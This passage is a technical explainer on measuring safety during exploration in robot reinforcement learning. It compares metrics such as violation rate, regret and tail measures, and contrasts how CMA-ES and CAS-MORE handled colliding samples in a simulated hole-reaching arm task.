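# Safety of exploratory samples in robot reinforcement learning

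## How a robot learns by trial, and what can be scored while it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying behaviours and receiving a number that rates each attempt. A robot's attempts are physical, so a bad motion can bend a gripper or strike a bystander. Researchers call the problem of limiting the harm a robot does while it is still learning "safe exploration". Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to trial and error itself, because a learner will sometimes try harmful behaviours on its way to good ones. The usual score measures only the final behaviour. The robot and the people near it are also exposed to every behaviour it tries along the way, often thousands of them, and rating those requires different measures.

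### The learning loop

Episodic reinforcement learning treats one whole movement as a single trial. For example, an arm might carry a sensor towards a wall and have to stop as close as it can without touching it. A short list of numbers, called parameters, sets the shape of the movement, such as how far each joint turns at each stage. A controller then converts that shape into motor torques. About 15 parameters are enough for a simple arm movement.

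The learner keeps a search distribution over these parameters, usually a Gaussian, written $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$. Its centre $\mu$, the mean, is the current best guess. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ sets how far, and in which directions, candidates scatter around that guess. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024), in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that many methods share:

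1. Draw a batch of samples from the search distribution. Each sample is one complete set of parameters. Their robot experiments, all in simulation, used 64 per batch.
2. Run each sample from start to finish. One such run is a rollout.
3. Give each rollout a single number, its fitness.
4. Move the mean and reshape the covariance so that the next batch falls more often where fitness was high, then start again.

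Methods differ mainly in the last step. The cross-entropy method, one of the simplest, keeps the few best samples and fits the next Gaussian to them. CMA-ES weights samples by their rank, and CAS-MORE fits a quadratic model to the scores. In all of these methods, the learner never has to run the mean itself unless someone asks to test it.

### Two kinds of noise

Scores within a batch differ for two reasons. The learner scatters its samples on purpose, since it cannot find a better movement without trying different ones. That is exploration. Sensors, contacts and surroundings vary as well, so the same sample can earn a different fitness each time it runs. That is outcome noise. If $f(x,\xi)$ is the fitness of sample $x$ under outcome noise $\xi$, then Hüttenrauch and Neumann's objective averages over both:

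$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}[F(x)],\qquad F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[f(x,\xi)].$$

The total variance of the scores splits the same way, into $\mathrm{Var}_x[F(x)]$, which comes from exploration, and $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\xi f(x,\xi)]$, which comes from outcome noise in the world. Once learning stops and the robot runs only the mean, the variance from exploration disappears but the outcome noise remains. An experimenter can measure this noise separately by running one sample many times.

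*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists six places where randomness can enter: the robot's dynamics, its starting position, the parameters, the reward signal, the sensor readings and the motor commands. Noise in the parameters is exploration if the learner adds it and can switch it off, and outcome noise if it remains when the robot is put to use.

### A harmless mean with harmful samples

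Suppose the wall arm has a single parameter, the gap at which it aims to stop. The mean is 20 mm, exploration has a standard deviation of 12 mm, and outcome noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm. Because the two errors are independent, the gap left by an exploratory rollout has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12^2+5^2}=13$ mm. When the arm always aims for the mean, it touches the wall only if outcome noise exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Exploratory rollouts touch it 6.2% of the time, roughly 2,000 times as often.

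The mean becomes even less typical as the number of parameters grows. In $n$ dimensions, a Gaussian sample usually lies about $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, or nearly four for 15 parameters, so hardly any sample resembles the behaviour in the results table.

How much this matters depends on how controllers near the mean behave. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, point out that small shifts in parameters can turn a stable gait into an unstable one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbed 64 copies of a trained controller by growing amounts and recorded the distance at which half of them could no longer do the task. For controllers from evolution strategies, which learn by perturbing parameters, that distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times the distance for PPO, a common deep-learning method that learns from individual actions, depending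 on how failure was defined. The test measured only lost performance, and a controller can fail at a task without hurting anything.

Harm also lasts longer than the effect of a low score. A poor rollout uses up one trial, and later batches can make up for it, but a cracked sensor stays cracked and spoils later measurements. Starting with a small spread slows learning, but Hüttenrauch and Neumann remark in a footnote that it is often necessary where wide initial exploration would produce dangerous samples, as in robotics.

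### Scoring one batch of ten rollouts

The batch below is invented and uses the mean and noise given above. Fitness starts at 100 and loses one point per millimetre of gap, and another 60 if the sensor touches the wall. The safety function $g$ is the peak force on the wall, and its limit $h$ is 10 newtons. The last column counts how often the motors reversed under heavy load.

| Rollout | Gap aimed for (mm) | Gap left (mm) | Peak force (N) | Fitness | Load reversals |
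|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 3 |
| 2 | 29 | 27 | 0 | 73 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 91 | 4 |
| 4 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | touched | 35 | 40 | 6 |
| 6 | 33 | 31 | 0 | 69 | 2 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 86 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | touched | 6 | 40 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 9 |

In rollout 5, the robot aimed at a point behind the wall, so exploration caused that collision. In rollout 9, it aimed to stop short of the wall, but outcome noise carried it the last 4 mm to the wall.

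*Fitness at the mean*, $F(\mu)$, is 80 and doesn't depend on anything in the table. Hüttenrauch and Neumann observe that standard optimization benchmarks typically use only this number, which is reasonable for a mathematical function, where a bad sample wastes only computing time.

The *average fitness of the samples*, $\bar f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$, is 73. It estimates $J$, whose true value here is about 76. Good rollouts offset bad ones in the average, so ten gentle rollouts that each scored 73 would give the same result.

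*Regret* compares what the robot ran with the best it could have run, $R=\sum_i\left(F^\ast-F(x_i)\right)$. Under this scoring the best aim is a gap of 9 mm, with an expected fitness $F^\ast$ of about 89. Using the observed scores in place of the unknown $F(x_i)$, the batch has a regret of 160, or 16 per rollout. However, the best-scoring aim is not necessarily safe. An arm that always aims for 9 mm has zero regret and still touches the wall in nearly 4% of rollouts. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only with solutions that respect the safety limit, as *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) does. In one of its tests, regret was 15,382 over 15,552 episodes. The best safe solution in that task earns 1 per episode, so during the run the learner missed nearly all the reward that this solution would have earned.

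The *violation rate* is the share of rollouts over the limit, $V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g_i>h]$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Here it is 10%, because rollout 5 is over the limit and rollout 9, at 6 newtons, is not. The rate doesn't measure how far a rollout exceeds the limit, so an impact of 11 newtons would count the same as one of 200.

*Cumulative violations* add up over the whole of learning, either as a count, $K=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g_i>h]$, or as an excess, $E=\sum_i \max(0,\,g_i-h)$. The batch adds 1 to the count and 25 newtons to the excess. Both totals grow with the length of the run, which suits damage but makes short and long runs hard to compare. If the differences $g_i-h$ are summed before negative values are cut off, the batch's excess is zero, because the nine gentle rollouts offset the hard knock and the average force,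 4.1 newtons, is well under the limit. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* defines cumulative violation this way. This version fits a limit on expected cost, but such a limit gives no guarantee for any single trajectory, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states.

A *tail measure* looks only at the worst cases. With fitness sorted from lowest to highest, the average of the worst 10% is

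$$T_{0.1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{(i)},\qquad k=\lceil 0.1N\rceil .$$

In a batch of ten, that is a single rollout, with a fitness of 40. The light brush in rollout 9 ties with the hard knock in rollout 5. Applied to force instead of fitness, the same measure gives 35 newtons and distinguishes the two. Both versions use little data, since even a batch of 64 contributes only seven rollouts.

*Physical wear* is summed over every rollout, safe or not, as $W=\sum_i w_i$, which comes to 40 load reversals in this batch. If a part survives 20,000 reversals, it lasts 500 such batches. The rollout with the highest fitness broke no limit, but it wore the motors most because it braked late. Counting reversals gives only a rough measure of wear, since gearbox fatigue also depends on the size of each load.

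The next update can raise fitness and make exploratory samples safer while making the mean less safe. If the cross-entropy method keeps the three best samples (rollouts 3, 7 and 10), the mean moves from 20 mm to 10.3 mm and the exploration spread shrinks from 12 mm to 1.7 mm. Fitness at the mean rises from 80 to about 88. Exploratory rollouts now touch the wall in about 2.5% of cases instead of 6.2%, but runs at the mean, which almost never touched it before, now do so about 2% of the time.

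### What a clean record can establish

Small violation rates add up quickly over a batch. If each sample has a 1% chance of breaking a limit, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one violation among 64 is

$$1-0.99^{64}\approx 0.47 .$$

A learner that needs 100 batches should expect 64 violations at that rate.

A short run of rollouts without a violation is only weak evidence that the true violation rate is low. If that rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ rollouts are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. A hundred clean rollouts are thus compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%. For ten clean rollouts, the exact bound is 26%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean rollouts, or more than eight hours of motion at ten seconds each. The formula also assumes that every rollout comes from the same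 search distribution. A learner changes its distribution after every batch, so past clean rollouts are weaker evidence about the next batch than the formula implies.

### Variability in published evaluations

Flageat and colleagues object to the habit of summarizing a controller by its average return, the name for fitness in most of this literature. Their example is a breakfast robot that cooks superbly 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, against one that cooks a plainer breakfast every day. Both can have the same average. They propose to report the spread as well, through the median absolute deviation, and to combine the two in a lower confidence bound:

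$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}\left(|R_i-\mathrm{median}(R)|\right),\qquad \mathrm{LCB}=P-\alpha\,\mathrm{MAD}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of one rollout, $P$ the average return, and $\alpha$ the weight that the user gives to consistency. Each finished controller was run 256 times on two simulated robots, a four-legged "Ant" and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. On Ant with noisy motor commands, controllers from an evolution strategy had a median deviation of 0.87, against 119 for SAC, a standard deep-learning method. The evolution strategy was not clearly more consistent on HalfCheetah, where its deviation was 182, against 139 for TD3, another deep-learning method.

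Consistency is a poor proxy for safety, however. With noise in its parameters, the evolution strategy's Ant had a deviation of only 0.02 but an average return of about −18, so it failed consistently. The median also discards the rare disasters that motivated the proposal. If the breakfast robot scores the same on every good day and only rarely burns the eggs, its median absolute deviation is zero and the lower confidence bound equals the average. Flageat and colleagues chose the median because it resists outliers, but for a robot near people the outliers are the data of interest, and a tail measure or a violation rate keeps them.

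Other research studies variation between whole training runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated tasks. They argue that the confidence intervals in most papers show uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with more runs, rather than how widely the runs differ. The standard deviation can also mislead. On a pendulum task, the band of one standard deviation around PPO's average left out the 30% of runs that had failed. They recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would show such failures but leaves out the worst 5% of runs.

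### Violations during training in safe-learning benchmarks

The stated purpose of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, was safety during learning. Its tasks mark unsafe events with a cost signal separate from the reward. In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues recommended measuring safety over all of the agent's actual experience, not just in separate tests. They used the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of time steps, though they acknowledged that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. In their results, averaged over 18 tasks and scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1, a version of PPO with an adaptive safety penalty finished with a constraint violation of 0.026, but its cost rate over training was 0.245. Some of that cost was within the permitted limit, but judging by the final controller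 alone would make training look much safer than it was.

Later benchmarks have followed the recommendation unevenly. Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) can record safety during training but leaves the question outside its scope. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, and their main tables rate only the final controller, over 128 test episodes. An appendix adds a cumulative measure for four of the methods on the easiest version of each task:

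$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\right)dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the controller's estimated cost per episode at time $t$ in training, $d$ is the limit, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training. The cut at zero sits inside the integral, so safe periods cannot cancel unsafe ones, although a single violent episode can still vanish inside $\hat C(t)$.

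In the main tables, a method called P3O had the highest reward among safe controllers in 8 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method. But the appendix shows that during training P3O violated the limit more than the other three methods on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. On a task where a simulated humanoid must keep under a speed limit, all four methods ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself.

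Papers that report a violation rate often define it differently. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of all training episodes that exceed the cost limit, along with the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. This measure comes closest to what a robot would have gone through in training. *CSPO* (2026) counts epochs, which are blocks of training, whose average cost exceeds the limit, but starts counting only after 30% of the training budget. This leaves out the early phase, when the learner has the least information about what is dangerous. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if it ever incurs a safety penalty, but measures the rate on held-out rollouts, separate from training. A rate of 2% could therefore describe a robot's whole learning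 history in one paper and only its tested behaviour in another. Safety Gym and CRAX run in simulation, where parts do not wear out, and neither includes wear among its costs.

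## A simulated arm reaching into a hole: a good mean with colliding samples

Few studies plot the score of the mean next to the collisions of the samples. Hüttenrauch and Neumann did so for a simulated arm that has to reach down a narrow hole without touching the ground. In their noise-free runs with a reward at every time step, CMA-ES reached deeper and scored higher at the mean than their own method, CAS-MORE. But CMA-ES often drew samples that hit the hole, while CAS-MORE settled on a slightly shallower reach that avoided collisions.

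### The arm, the hole and the reward

The arm moves in a vertical plane and has five links, each 1 m long, with a motor at every joint. The hole is 2 m from the base, 20 cm wide and 1 m deep. The arm starts upright and has 200 time steps to get its tip as far down the hole as it can. It can swing freely above ground but has very little room inside the hole. If the base is at ground level, an error of one degree in the base joint moves a tip at the bottom of the hole by about 3.5 cm vertically and 1.7 cm sideways.

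A probabilistic movement primitive builds the arm's trajectory from a few overlapping curves. Three curves for each of five joints give 15 parameters. Hüttenrauch and Neumann drew 64 samples per batch and repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

Let $y$ be the height of the tip, negative below ground, and $d$ its distance in metres from a point 10 cm below the centre of the entrance. The task reward is

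$$R=\begin{cases}0.25\,e^{-d} & \text{if the arm has collided}\\ e^{-d} & \text{if the tip is above ground}\\ 1+|y| & \text{if the tip is in the hole without a collision.}\end{cases}$$

(The published formula also puts the final time step in the first case. Taken literally, that would cancel the reward for depth in the version that gives its reward only at the end, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

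The reward rises as the tip approaches the entrance, reaches 1 as it enters, and climbs towards 2 at the bottom. If the tip touches the floor, $d$ is 0.9 and the reward drops to $0.25\,e^{-0.9}\approx 0.10$, so the best possible score and a very poor one are only a centimetre apart. An arm that stays upright scores only about 0.004, so crashing into the floor still earns more than standing still. A collision at the rim of the hole scores about 0.22, roughly twice as much as one on the floor. The reward does not depend on impact force, so a light touch and a violent blow at the same spot score the same.

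Hüttenrauch and Neumann tested two versions. The dense version gives $R$ at every time step and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. The sparse version gives $R$ only at the end and subtracts a smaller torque penalty throughout. A collision ends the rollout in both versions, so most of the penalty for colliding in the dense version is the reward that the arm can no longer collect. An arm that hits the floor halfway through loses nearly 2 points for each of the hundred remaining steps, while one that hits it on the last step loses less than 2 points.

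For each version they plotted four quantities over the course of training:

- the fitness of the mean;
- the average fitness of the samples in each batch;
- the share of samples that collided, which is the violation rate;
- the distance between the tip and the bottom of the hole at the end of the movement.

The reported results include no cumulative count of collisions. Each curve shows the interquartile mean over the training runs, which is the average after removing the top and bottom quarters of the values. For 20 runs, that removes the five with the most collisions. The interquartile mean describes a typical run well, but it leaves out the runs that would most worry the owner of a real arm.

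### Results without noise

With the dense reward, CMA-ES found a mean that reached closer to the bottom of the hole than CAS-MORE's and therefore scored higher. During the search, however, it often drew samples that collided with the walls, which lowered the average fitness of its batches. CAS-MORE kept some distance from the bottom; in one illustrated rollout after 200 batches, the arm's tip ended about 2 cm above it.

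Two related methods, MORE-LS and BBRL-TRPL, performed much like CAS-MORE. MORE-LS fits a model to the scores the same way CAS-MORE does but updates the search distribution differently. BBRL-TRPL follows the gradient of the expected fitness and limits the size of each update. It took about 0.44 seconds of computing per batch, compared with 0.011 seconds for CAS-MORE and 0.006 for CMA-ES.

The remaining methods mostly failed at the task. PPO, which chooses torques at every time step, moved the tip quickly towards the entrance but did not reliably get it inside. Individual runs often learned to reach in but soon lost the ability. SAC, TD3, the original MORE and a version of BBRL without update limits never learned to reach in. For any of these methods, a low collision rate would be little evidence of safety, because an arm that stays above the ground has little to hit.

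Hüttenrauch and Neumann introduced the sparse reward because a dense reward encourages fast movements that waste energy. With the sparse reward, CMA-ES gave inconsistent results across seeds even without noise, which they suspect happened because the starting parameters were too far from a good solution. Noise in the depth of the hole made its results worse. CAS-MORE consistently found good search distributions. MORE-LS and BBRL-TRPL still reached into the hole, though slightly less deeply, and every method that chose torques step by step failed. CMA-ES therefore does not always find the better mean, as it did with the dense reward.

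### How CMA-ES moves its search distribution

Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the method as a repeated cycle. With $\mu$ for the mean, $\sigma$ for the overall step size and $C$ for the matrix that sets the shape of the spread, it runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ samples, $x_k=\mu+\sigma y_k$, where each $y_k$ comes from $\mathcal{N}(0,C)$.
2. Run them all and sort them from best to worst. Write $x_{i:N}$ for the $i$-th best.
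3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best $M$ samples, usually about half the batch:
$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,x_{i:N},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_M>0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i=1.$$
4. Blend the old shape matrix with one built from the successful steps, $\sum_i w_i\,y_{i:N}\,y_{i:N}^{\mathsf T}$, so that similar steps become more likely. A further term adds the direction in which the mean has recently been moving.
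5. Adjust the step size. If recent moves of the mean point the same way, increase $\sigma$. If they cancel each other out, reduce it.

Step 4 measures the successful steps from the old mean, whereas the cross-entropy method measures them from the new one. In the invented batch of wall-touching rollouts, the three best samples aimed for gaps of 12, 11 and 8 mm, and the old mean was 20 mm. Their spread is 1.7 mm when measured from the new mean of 10.3 mm, but 9.8 mm when measured from the old mean. If CMA-ES used equal weights and left its step size unchanged, its new spread would lie between 9.8 and the previous 12 mm, depending on how much of the old matrix it kept. Between 17 and 21% of exploratory rollouts would then touch the wall, compared with 2.5% for the cross-entropy method. Hansen recommends measuring from the old mean because measuring from the new one shrinks the spread so fast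 that the search can stall before it finds a good solution.

Hüttenrauch and Neumann contrast MORE with methods that discard poor samples. CMA-ES does discard them when it moves its mean, but that description is only partly true of how it updates its spread. In the standard settings, step 4 gives the worse half of the batch negative weights, which narrows the search along the directions those samples took. A step and its mirror image change the covariance matrix in the same way, so a collision below the mean narrows the search above it just as much.

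### What the ranking leaves out

CMA-ES uses the scores only to sort the samples, so once collisions rank last, a heavier penalty has no further effect. Suppose four samples score 1.95, 1.90, 1.85 and 0.10, the last because of a collision. If the experimenter changes the 0.10 to −1,000, the order and every later step of the search stay the same.

Hansen counts this property among the method's strengths. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged, so a result on one function carries over to a whole class of functions. The user also doesn't have to choose a scale for the reward. For a robot, though, that scale may be the only indication of how much worse a broken joint is than a scratch.

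A simplified version of the hole task shows how differently the mean and the samples can perform. Suppose the learner controls only the depth at which the tip stops, the sampled depths have a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the reward has no torque penalty. The reward is 1 plus the depth in metres, unless the tip reaches the floor at 1 m, in which case the reward is 0.10.

Aiming at 0.90 m scores 1.90 at the mean and about 1.86 on average over the samples, only 2% of which collide. Aiming at 0.98 m raises the score at the mean to 1.98, but 34% of the samples hit the floor and the average drops to about 1.31.

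At 0.90 m, nearly all the samples are free of collisions, so the deepest ones rank highest. With the simple weights that Hansen suggests, which fall in equal steps over the better half of the batch, a large batch moves the mean to about 0.95 m, where 16% of samples collide. The mean keeps moving down to about 0.98 m, where collisions have excluded enough of the deepest samples from the better half to balance the downward pull of the rest. About a third of the samples collide at that depth, but none of them affects the mean directly, because they all fall in the worse half of the batch, which gets no weight.

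Narrowing the search doesn't solve this. Ranks have no scale, so the balance always lies 0.43 standard deviations above the floor, whatever the standard deviation is. If it shrinks from 5 cm to 1 cm, the mean moves closer to the floor and scores higher, while the share of colliding samples remains the same. A learner that maximizes expected fitness with the same spread would behave quite differently:

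| Spread of samples | What sets the mean | Aim (m) | Fitness at the mean | Average fitness of samples | Samples that collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Ranks | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.34 | 33% |
| 5 cm | Expected fitness | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.86 | 1% |
| 1 cm | Ranks | 0.996 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 33% |
| 1 cm | Expected fitness | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.2% |

At both spreads, using ranks gives a better mean but a far worse batch, as in Hüttenrauch and Neumann's dense-reward runs. The one-third figure is specific to this one-dimensional example and does not estimate the collision rate in their experiment, where 15 parameters interact and CMA-ES changes its spread as it runs.

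A heavier penalty helps only the learner that maximizes expected fitness. With a spread of 5 cm and a score of −10 for a collision, that learner's best aim moves up from 0.88 to 0.85 m, and collisions fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. The rank-based learner's aim stays at 0.98 m.

### How CAS-MORE uses the size of the scores

Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced MORE, short for model-based relative entropy stochastic search, in 2015. Hüttenrauch and Neumann's version adds "coordinate ascent" and "step size adaptation", which gives the name CAS-MORE. Instead of sorting the samples, it fits a quadratic model to their scores:

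$$\hat F(x)=-\tfrac12\,x^{\mathsf T}A\,x+a^{\mathsf T}x+a_0 .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how sharply the fitted surface curves, and the vector $a$ describes its slope. A collision that scores −10 lowers this surface much more than one that scores 0.10. With 15 parameters, the full model has 136 coefficients, and the method fits all of them only once it has at least 150 samples. It first fits only a slope, then adds curvature along each parameter separately, and later adds interactions between parameters. Because it reuses recent samples, it can fit the full model in the third batch when each batch has 64 samples.

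A quadratic surface fitted by ordinary least squares cannot reproduce a cliff like the one at the floor of the hole, but Hüttenrauch and Neumann show that the fit still gives, on average, the direction that most improves expected fitness for a Gaussian search distribution. In the simplified task with a mean at 0.90 m and a spread of 5 cm, that direction is upwards, because aiming slightly shallower loses little depth and avoids some collisions. The ranking rule would instead move the same mean down.

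The model is reliable only near the samples that produced it, so CAS-MORE limits how much each update can change the search distribution. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The original MORE had a single limit for the whole distribution. When Hüttenrauch and Neumann raised that limit to make the mean move faster, most of the extra change went into the covariance, and the search became unstable. CAS-MORE therefore updates the mean and covariance separately.

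For the mean, the covariance stays fixed and the limit becomes

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu_t)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu-\mu_t)\le\varepsilon_\mu .$$

The new mean is a compromise between the old mean and the top of the fitted surface:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\left(\lambda\Sigma_t^{-1}+A\right)^{-1}\left(\lambda\Sigma_t^{-1}\mu_t+a\right).$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new mean closer to the old one, and the method sets $\lambda$ to keep the move within the limit. In the robot tasks, $\varepsilon_\mu$ was 0.05, which allows a move of at most $\sqrt{2\times0.05}\approx0.32$ standard deviations per batch. The default value of 0.5 would allow a move of up to one standard deviation.

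For the covariance, the mean stays fixed and the update is

$$\Sigma_{t+1}^{-1}=\Sigma_t^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{\nu}A ,$$

where $\nu$ plays the same part as $\lambda$. The search narrows in directions where fitness falls away steeply on both sides of a peak. The limit $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ was 0.005, so the variance in any one direction could grow by about 15% or shrink by about 13% per batch.

Finally, CAS-MORE adjusts the overall spread with a rule borrowed from CMA-ES. It keeps a smoothed sum $p$ of recent moves of the mean and compares its length with a target length $p^{\ast}$, which is close to what unrelated moves would produce. Every standard deviation is then multiplied by

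$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{n}\left(1-\frac{\lVert p\rVert}{p^{\ast}}\right)\right),$$

with $n=15$ parameters and $\alpha=0.1$ in the robot tasks. If the mean moves back and forth without progress, the spread shrinks by up to 0.7% per batch. If it keeps moving one way, the spread grows. The original MORE could only reduce its spread, so a cautious, narrow start condemned it to slow learning. CAS-MORE can start narrow and widen the search later.

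### Limits on change and limits on harm

Limits on each update restrict only how much one batch can differ from the last, so they do not by themselves prevent collisions. A move of 0.32 standard deviations can change the probability of any event, including a collision, by at most about 13 percentage points, but the next move can change it by up to that much again. In the simplified task with a spread of 5 cm, each move can cover 1.6 cm. One move down from 0.90 m doubles the collision rate from 2.3% to 4.6%, and after five moves about a third of the samples collide. The limits allow all of these moves. CAS-MORE avoids them because collisions lower the expected fitness. If the reward ignored contact with the floor, the same limits would let the arm descend all the way.

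The limits also don't make a dangerous start safe. If half of the first batch collides and the limits allow only a small change, nearly half of the second batch may collide too.

*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (Kimiaei and Kungurtsev, 2025) lists CAS-MORE under "Robustness and safety", alongside LB-SGD. LB-SGD keeps its trials within stated constraints with high probability if it starts from a safe point and its other assumptions hold. CAS-MORE has no such guarantee, and it has no safety function, no threshold and no test that a sample must pass before the robot runs it. A later variant of CMA-ES adds such a test, so a method can combine ranking with explicit safety limits.

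### How strong the evidence against ranking is

An earlier version of the paper, *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2022), gives the fullest argument for judging the samples and makes regret the central idea. Hüttenrauch and Neumann argue that ranking-based methods usually produce a good mean but ignore how poorly the samples perform along the way, since it is often unclear what quantity the ranks optimize. Maximizing expected fitness favors keeping the whole distribution away from regions of low fitness.

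The comparison between methods in the later experiment supports this explanation. MORE-LS has a single limit on the whole distribution and no adaptive spread, and BBRL-TRPL has no quadratic model, yet both performed about as well as CAS-MORE with the dense reward. All three use the scores themselves instead of ranks, but they also limit each update tightly. Hüttenrauch and Neumann chose the limits of 0.05 and 0.005 "for more careful exploration" and mention no matching change to CMA-ES. A slower CMA-ES might have collided less during its descent, although the simplified task suggests it would still have ended up close to the floor.

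The 2022 version separately tests the hole task without noise, in 25 trials. CMA-ES and XNES, another ranking-based method, again drew many colliding samples. In some trials they also moved the mean into the ground late in training, so even the final solution was not reliably safe. CAS-MORE, however, failed to solve the task with its usual score scaling. The batches were probably small. The paper gives 60 samples per batch for this task but applies a fivefold increase only to noisy runs, which would leave 12 for this one.

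CAS-MORE succeeded only after Hüttenrauch and Neumann clipped extreme scores. Their procedure rescales the scores, marks as outliers any more than three standard deviations from the average, and repeats this on the remaining scores until they are more evenly spread. It then replaces each outlier with the lowest or highest remaining score. With clipping, CAS-MORE's mean performed comparably to those of the ranking-based methods, and its samples rarely hit the ground.

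Clipping was also necessary when the reward was changed to the negative squared distance from the bottom of the hole, minus a large penalty for any contact. The arm reached down the hole with clipping, but without it CAS-MORE kept the tip near the entrance and never reached inside, presumably because the penalty dominated the fitted model.

These results show that when a method uses the size of the scores, a severe penalty can spoil the model that is supposed to account for it. Clipping fixes the model, but it counts all collisions beyond the cut-off equally and so discards some of the information that ranking also discards. Hüttenrauch and Neumann acknowledge that clipping changes the objective, though less drastically than ranking does. They did not need clipping in the 2024 experiment, which had 64 samples per batch and a reward that never falls far below zero.

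### The case for scoring only the mean

In many uses of these methods, the quality of individual samples doesn't matter. Hansen defines the aim as finding one or more points with as good a value as possible, and measures the effort of the search by the number of evaluations, so a terrible sample counts the same as an excellent one. Common measures of performance are the average number of evaluations needed to reach a target and the median of the best value found within a budget.

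Hüttenrauch and Neumann also tested CAS-MORE on a standard benchmark that scores only the mean, using 24 mathematical functions with 2 to 40 parameters from a suite called COCO. The functions are deterministic, so a point that scores well once will always score well, and the task is to find one such point with few evaluations. CAS-MORE was comparable to CMA-ES overall, but did better on several functions with long, narrow valleys and worse on some where a quadratic surface fits poorly.

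The same reasoning could apply to the noise-free arm. If an engineer trains it in simulation and then uses only the final mean, the collisions do no damage and the deeper reach is better. CMA-ES also needs about half as much computing time per batch as CAS-MORE. Judging CMA-ES by its samples' average fitness would penalize it for exploration that ends with training.

The disagreement depends on how much harm a collision does. Suppose the repairs and lost time from one collision are equivalent to $c$ ordinary rollouts. A batch of 64 samples with $K$ collisions is then equivalent to $64+cK$ rollouts. If $c$ is zero, Hansen's way of counting is correct. If $c$ is 50, a collision rate of 2% doubles the total, and a rate of one third makes it nearly 18 times as high. Average fitness accounts for this only if the experimenter has built the harm of a collision into the reward. The hole task's reward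 doesn't do so, because its factor of 0.25 isn't based on any estimate of damage.

### What 60,000 rollouts would mean for a real arm

These experiments were simulated, so no real robot was at risk. A collision ends the rollout, and the next rollout starts with an undamaged arm. Hüttenrauch and Neumann call their simulation of the arm "rather crude".

The training curves cover 12 million interactions (single time steps). At 200 steps per rollout, that is about 60,000 rollouts, or some 940 batches. A real arm that needed ten seconds per rollout would have to run nonstop for a week. If 2% of its rollouts ended in a collision, it would hit something 1,200 times. In the simplified task with a spread of 5 cm, only 1% of samples collide at the aim that maximizes expected fitness, but even that rate would lead to about 600 collisions.

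## Noisy outcomes in hole reaching, table tennis and beer pong

In the noise-free hole task, the floor always lay 1 m down, so a movement that worked once would always work. Hüttenrauch and Neumann also trained the arm with a floor whose depth varied slightly between rollouts. With this noise, CMA-ES no longer found the better mean it had found with the dense reward, and it settled on movements that hit the ground. They also compared the methods on three other noisy tasks, in which a simulated robot returns a table-tennis ball, throws a ball into a cup or jumps onto a box.

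### How a lucky rollout misleads the ranking

The simulation draws a new hole depth for each rollout, uniformly between 0.98 and 1.02 m. In the simplified task from the noise-free case, a clean reach scores 1 plus the depth in metres and a collision scores 0.10.

| Aim (m) | Rollouts that collide | Score when lucky | Average fitness | Chance of outranking the 0.98 m aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 1.98 | 1.98 | – |
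| 0.99 | 25% | 1.99 | 1.52 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 50% |
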